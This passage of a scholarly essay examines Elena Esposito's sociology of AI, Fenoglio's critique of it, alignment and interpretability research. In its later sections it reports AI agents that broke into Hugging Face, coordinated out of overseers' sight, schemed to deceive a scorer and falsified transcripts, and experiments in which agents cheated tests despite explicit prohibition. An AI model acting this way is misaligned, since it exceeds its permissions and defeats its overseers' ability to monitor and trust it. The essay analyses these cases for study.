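Esposito comes closest to questions of money in her research on insurance. As she explained in the interview, people pay into a common pool because nobody knows who will have an accident. If ten out of a hundred drivers will each cause damage of 1,000 euros, the pool can cover the damage if every driver pays 100 euros. An insurer that knew which ten would cause the damage could charge them 1,000 euros each and the others almost nothing, so the ten would in effect no longer have insurance.

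Esposito and Alberto Cevolini have asked whether such predictions will exclude people from coverage and weaken solidarity among policyholders. Both questions concern who would be worse off, and Esposito reached them by asking what insurance does for society. In the abstract of a 2025 article, the two also list a better loss ratio among the possible benefits of monitoring customers. The loss ratio is the share of premium income that an insurer pays out in claims, so lowering it can raise profits. In the abstract, they present the better ratio as a gain in efficiency and do not say whether customers or shareholders would benefit.

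In work on the COVID-19 pandemic, Esposito, Heimstädt and Egbert do discuss a particular company: Palantir, an American data company with police customers, which worked with Britain's National Health Service. In the abstract, they define the challenge as managing exchanges between public health and public safety while preserving the autonomy of each. Egbert and Lena Ulbricht give more attention to Palantir's own power in a study of its police platform in the German state of Hesse. Using a theory of digital platforms, they found many obstacles to regulating it and pointed to the separation of powers, public transparency and civil rights.

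Systems theorists could study ownership with their own tools. Following Esposito's advice to explain the normal as improbable, they could ask how it became normal for a few companies to own models built from what millions of people wrote. Her theory does not prevent her from asking this, so the objection applies to a gap in her work rather than a limit of Luhmann's concepts.

A deeper disagreement is about how much power money has. Esposito said in the interview that modern society has no single hierarchy. The economy, science, law and politics each put their own concerns first, and none can impose them on all the others. Her example was that money can pay for vaccine research but cannot guarantee a discovery. A political economist could accept the example and still argue that companies rich enough to build the leading models also influence which research gets done and which laws pass. Researchers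 could investigate this, for instance by comparing what AI researchers study before and after they accept company funding.

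## Control without understanding: opaque machines and AI safety

Esposito's third claim is that people can control machines without understanding them. She argued for it in the same 2021 reply in which she defended criticism without "knowing better". Learning algorithms, she wrote in its abstract, "do not have to be understood, but controlled as communication partners". She has since returned to the idea in a German book, *Kommunikation mit unverständlichen Maschinen* ("Communication with incomprehensible machines").

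### Non-trivial machines

People often call algorithms black boxes. Esposito follows the cyberneticist Ross Ashby in asking who finds them obscure, and why. Sometimes a company keeps its algorithm secret, or the observer lacks the training to follow it. She sees nothing new in either case, since some well-established statistical methods also looked opaque for a long time. She does see something new in a machine that stays obscure to every observer, however competent, because it learns from clues its programmers don't know about.

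She describes such algorithms with von Foerster's concept of the non-trivial machine, a machine whose inputs change its internal state, so that outsiders cannot predict its output. A trivial machine always gives the same output y for the same input x:

y = F(x)

In a non-trivial machine, the output also depends on the internal state z, and each input can replace that state with a new one, z′:

y = F(x, z) and z′ = Z(x, z)

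Suppose a machine has two buttons. Button A produces "yes" in state 1 and "no" in state 2. Button B always produces "no" and also switches the state. Someone who starts in state 1 and presses A, B and A again sees "yes", "no" and "no". Button A has given two different answers, although the machine followed its rules.

An outsider could work out this small machine by trial and error, but the number of possible rule sets grows very fast as states are added. With two buttons, two answers and *m* states, a designer could write (2*m*)²ᵐ different sets of rules, which is 256 for two states, about 17 million for four and about 10²⁶ for ten.

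Esposito stresses that people build opaque machines, that the machines' rules fully determine what they do, and that their opacity is no sign of consciousness or a will of their own.

The argument works for an observer who sees only inputs and outputs. AI developers can do more: they can read every number inside a language model, restore an earlier state and run the same input again. They lack an account of what those billions of numbers do, but researchers can make progress on that. Esposito herself asks who finds the machine obscure. The answer depends on the observer, but she infers too quickly that what is obscure to an outsider is obscure to everyone.

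### Machines that "do what is requested"

How can people control a machine if they can't trace the causes of its behaviour? Esposito points out that sociologists asked this in the 1980s about technologies in which many complex processes run at once. She doesn't describe a procedure in the reply, but an everyday comparison is a manager, who directs employees by giving instructions, asking questions and checking the work, without needing to know anything about their brains. The comparison is limited because an employee, unlike a machine, can make a promise and answer for breaking it.

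Esposito agrees with Loosen and Scholl that an algorithm's result may be formally correct and still inadequate. They see this as the problem, rather than how to make algorithms behave as instructed, because algorithms "are determined machines and do what is requested".

Researchers in technical AI safety could object to this. They test, train, monitor or interpret AI models to prevent harmful behaviour, and much of their work exists because models do not reliably do what people ask. It includes work on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and on reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Dario Amodei and others wrote about reward hacking in 2016. Esposito's 2021 reply does not mention alignment, reward hacking, model evaluations or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

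The weak point is the word "requested", because developers of a learning system make requests in more than one way. They write a scoring rule, and they or their users also give instructions in words. A coding model that rewrites the tests instead of repairing the program has satisfied the scoring rule and ignored the instructions. Esposito could call this a formally correct but inadequate result, and that answer is good enough if the instructions didn't forbid rewriting the tests. But if they did, the model has disobeyed, and getting algorithms to behave as instructed is still a problem.

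She came closer to the subject in 2026, when she attributed misalignment to conflicts among the people who shape a model. Her explanation allows for a machine that satisfies one person's request by violating another's.

### Fenoglio's three conditions

Fenoglio, who works in computer science at University College London, tries to apply Esposito's account to the debate about alignment. He writes that her account is closer to his own than any other he examined, but he objects that she inherits Luhmann's silence on norms. In his view, she can explain how a chatbot's answer enters communication, but not why some answers count as correct or justified and others don't.

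He fills the gap with the work of the American philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something means taking on a commitment. If a colleague says that a bridge is closed, others may ask how she knows, plan their route accordingly, and trust her less if the bridge turns out to be open. Brandom uses the term "scorekeeping" for keeping track of all this. Participants have normative standing, meaning that they can make commitments and others can hold them to account for these.

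Fenoglio argues that language models have no such standing, and he calls communication with them asymmetric. He defines this asymmetry by three conditions: only people decide whether an output is correct, only people are accountable for the consequences of using it, and an output counts for nothing until people take it up, even if only to reject it. These conditions hold however capable the model is, though Fenoglio warns that better models make them easier to forget.

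A strict follower of Luhmann would object that communication no longer runs on its own if it needs people's judgement in this way. Fenoglio accepts this and says he departs from Luhmann deliberately. His complaint is still a little unfair to Luhmann, whose sociology of law defined norms as expectations that people keep even when others disappoint them. Esposito could use that definition, without passing judgement herself, to describe users who still expect honesty from a chatbot after it has invented a source.

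### Alignment as "constraint engineering"

Fenoglio rejects the common description of alignment as giving an AI system the right goals. He argues that language models have no goals to bring into line with human values, and he prefers to call alignment "constraint engineering". Developers who train a model on human ratings make some outputs more likely and others less likely, but in his view they don't give the model reasons to prefer some outputs over others. Reward hacking is still real, he adds, just as metal fatigue is real in an aircraft, which has no goals either.

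A safety researcher who accepted all this could go on using the same tests and training methods. Fenoglio says he is only redescribing this work as quality control over artifacts instead of negotiation with agents. But the researcher would treat responsibility differently, keeping it with the people who build and deploy the systems. Research budgets might also change, since Fenoglio predicts that researchers who believe in machine intentions will look for solutions inside the machine and invest too little in institutions. He offers no evidence for this prediction.

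He treats normative standing as a position within a practice, not an ability, so nothing a model does in an experiment could show that it has this standing. That is a reasonable view of a status, since someone who knows the law perfectly is still not a judge until somebody appoints her. He leaves open whether future institutions might give machines such a position.

But it doesn't follow that models have no goals. A safety researcher can use observable behaviour to define the term, so that a system has a goal if it keeps working towards the same result and finds another way when someone blocks the first. A chess program has a goal in this sense, even though nobody holds it accountable. Fenoglio also argues that models merely generate outputs through statistical processes, but a system that works this way could still pursue a result.

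### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' messages and written reasoning on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, which OpenAI had not requested, although it had in a sense requested a passing score. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked, and they went ahead even though they recognised that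 the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

Esposito's concept of second-order observation nevertheless describes the form of the episode well, because the agents were responding to how they expected to be observed. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained an answer, and before the attack, most of the activity on the board went into ways of deceiving the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not built any such check. An investigator who studied only the real scorer would have missed the reason for much of what the agents did.

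The episode is less encouraging for the idea of controlling machines as communication partners, because such control depends on reading what the machines write. The agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. The investigators also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

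Fenoglio, who wrote before METR published its findings, calls the break-in unsupervised execution, not autonomy, because people had set the objective, the permissions and the boundary, and human institutions detected the breach and answered for it. This view helps with the question of responsibility, since it prevents a company from blaming its software, but it helps less with control. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were doing so. Fenoglio grants that machines can outrun human oversight, but also writes that groups of agents coordinate under protocols that people designed. But on the message board, the agents developed their own conventions for claiming work and vetoing steps, and one agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

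### When the receivers are machines

The message board raises a problem for both theories because machines sent the messages to other machines. Esposito defines communication as requiring a receiver who understands. If algorithms understand nothing, the agents organised an attack without communicating, and communication began only when people read the messages. If the agents did communicate, then some algorithms understand in the sense her theory requires. Fenoglio accepts the first conclusion, writing that an exchange no person reads may have effects but has no communicative standing. He compares a system without people to signal processing.

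In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments on such exchanges, using about 20,000 agents, most of which ran on one OpenAI model. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that every correct program failed it. Vaid forbade them to write code to suit particular tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents that worked alone, 7 per cent cheated.

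Other agents worked in teams and could read their teammates' earlier programs, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated.

Understanding in Luhmann's sense requires the agents to take the code as something conveyed to them. Vaid didn't set out to test this, but two of the experiments come close because they varied the code's apparent source. In one, all 84 agents copied a cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. In the other, it made no difference whether working code came from an accepted teammate or had no author. The evidence is mixed, and the agents might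 in any case treat an author's name as just one more piece of information. A better test would show all the agents the same code from a teammate and tell only some of them that the teammate had posted it as a warning.

The results support Esposito's claim about control better than her claim about obedience. Vaid changed the agents' behaviour by changing what they read. Among agents with no earlier work to copy, 30 of 68 cheated after reading a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 who did not read it. This also fits Esposito's explanation of misalignment, since the instructions forbade the trick while that sentence seemed to reward it.

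Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating, but they worked much better before the system had approved a cheat. Among warned agents, 20 per cent cheated when the cheat they saw had no label, and 82 per cent did when the record marked it as accepted.

What the agents read does not explain why models differ. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same kind of accepted cheat but reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this. Developers who wanted to make other models equally resistant would have to study that training, and a theory of communication would help them little.

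Fenoglio could reply, correctly, that people wrote the automatic check and are responsible for its effects. But Vaid uses "norm" in the social-psychology sense of what members of a group see others do. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one. A norm of this kind can spread among machines that have no normative standing, and it can do harm before any person has judged an output.

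### Looking inside the machine

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of priorities. It had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining the mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is proving easier. Smith and seven colleagues had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

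Esposito could take this as support, since two leading teams no longer make a full understanding of the machine their main route to safety. But Lindsey says that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may stop being enough as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team therefore wants monitors that inspect internal activity directly. This counts against Esposito, because reading what a model writes is how one would supervise it as a communication partner.

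Such monitors need only a partial understanding of the machine. Vaid built a simple one for a small open model, a probe that detects the internal pattern associated with permission to cheat. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was allowed), agents scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without labels. The margins of error overlap, so the effect of the label is uncertain. Still, the probe gives information that the agents' answers alone would not.

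Anthropic describes a further step, training Claude to translate its internal activity, which consists of numbers, into text that people can read. In Esposito's terms, people then receive an utterance about the machine's workings and can use it without following the calculations. They cannot use her theory to judge whether the translation is accurate, because people can understand a false translation as easily as a true one, and communication occurs in both cases. Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

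To check a translation, researchers have to intervene in the machine. Fenoglio describes an earlier experiment in which Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model and measured how this affected the model's reports about itself. The model showed some awareness of its internal state, but very unreliably. Fenoglio sets such findings aside because they concern causes and not normative standing. But an operator deciding whether to stop a model cannot ignore them, because the operator needs to know when the translation describes a harmless plan while the model is carrying out a harmful one.
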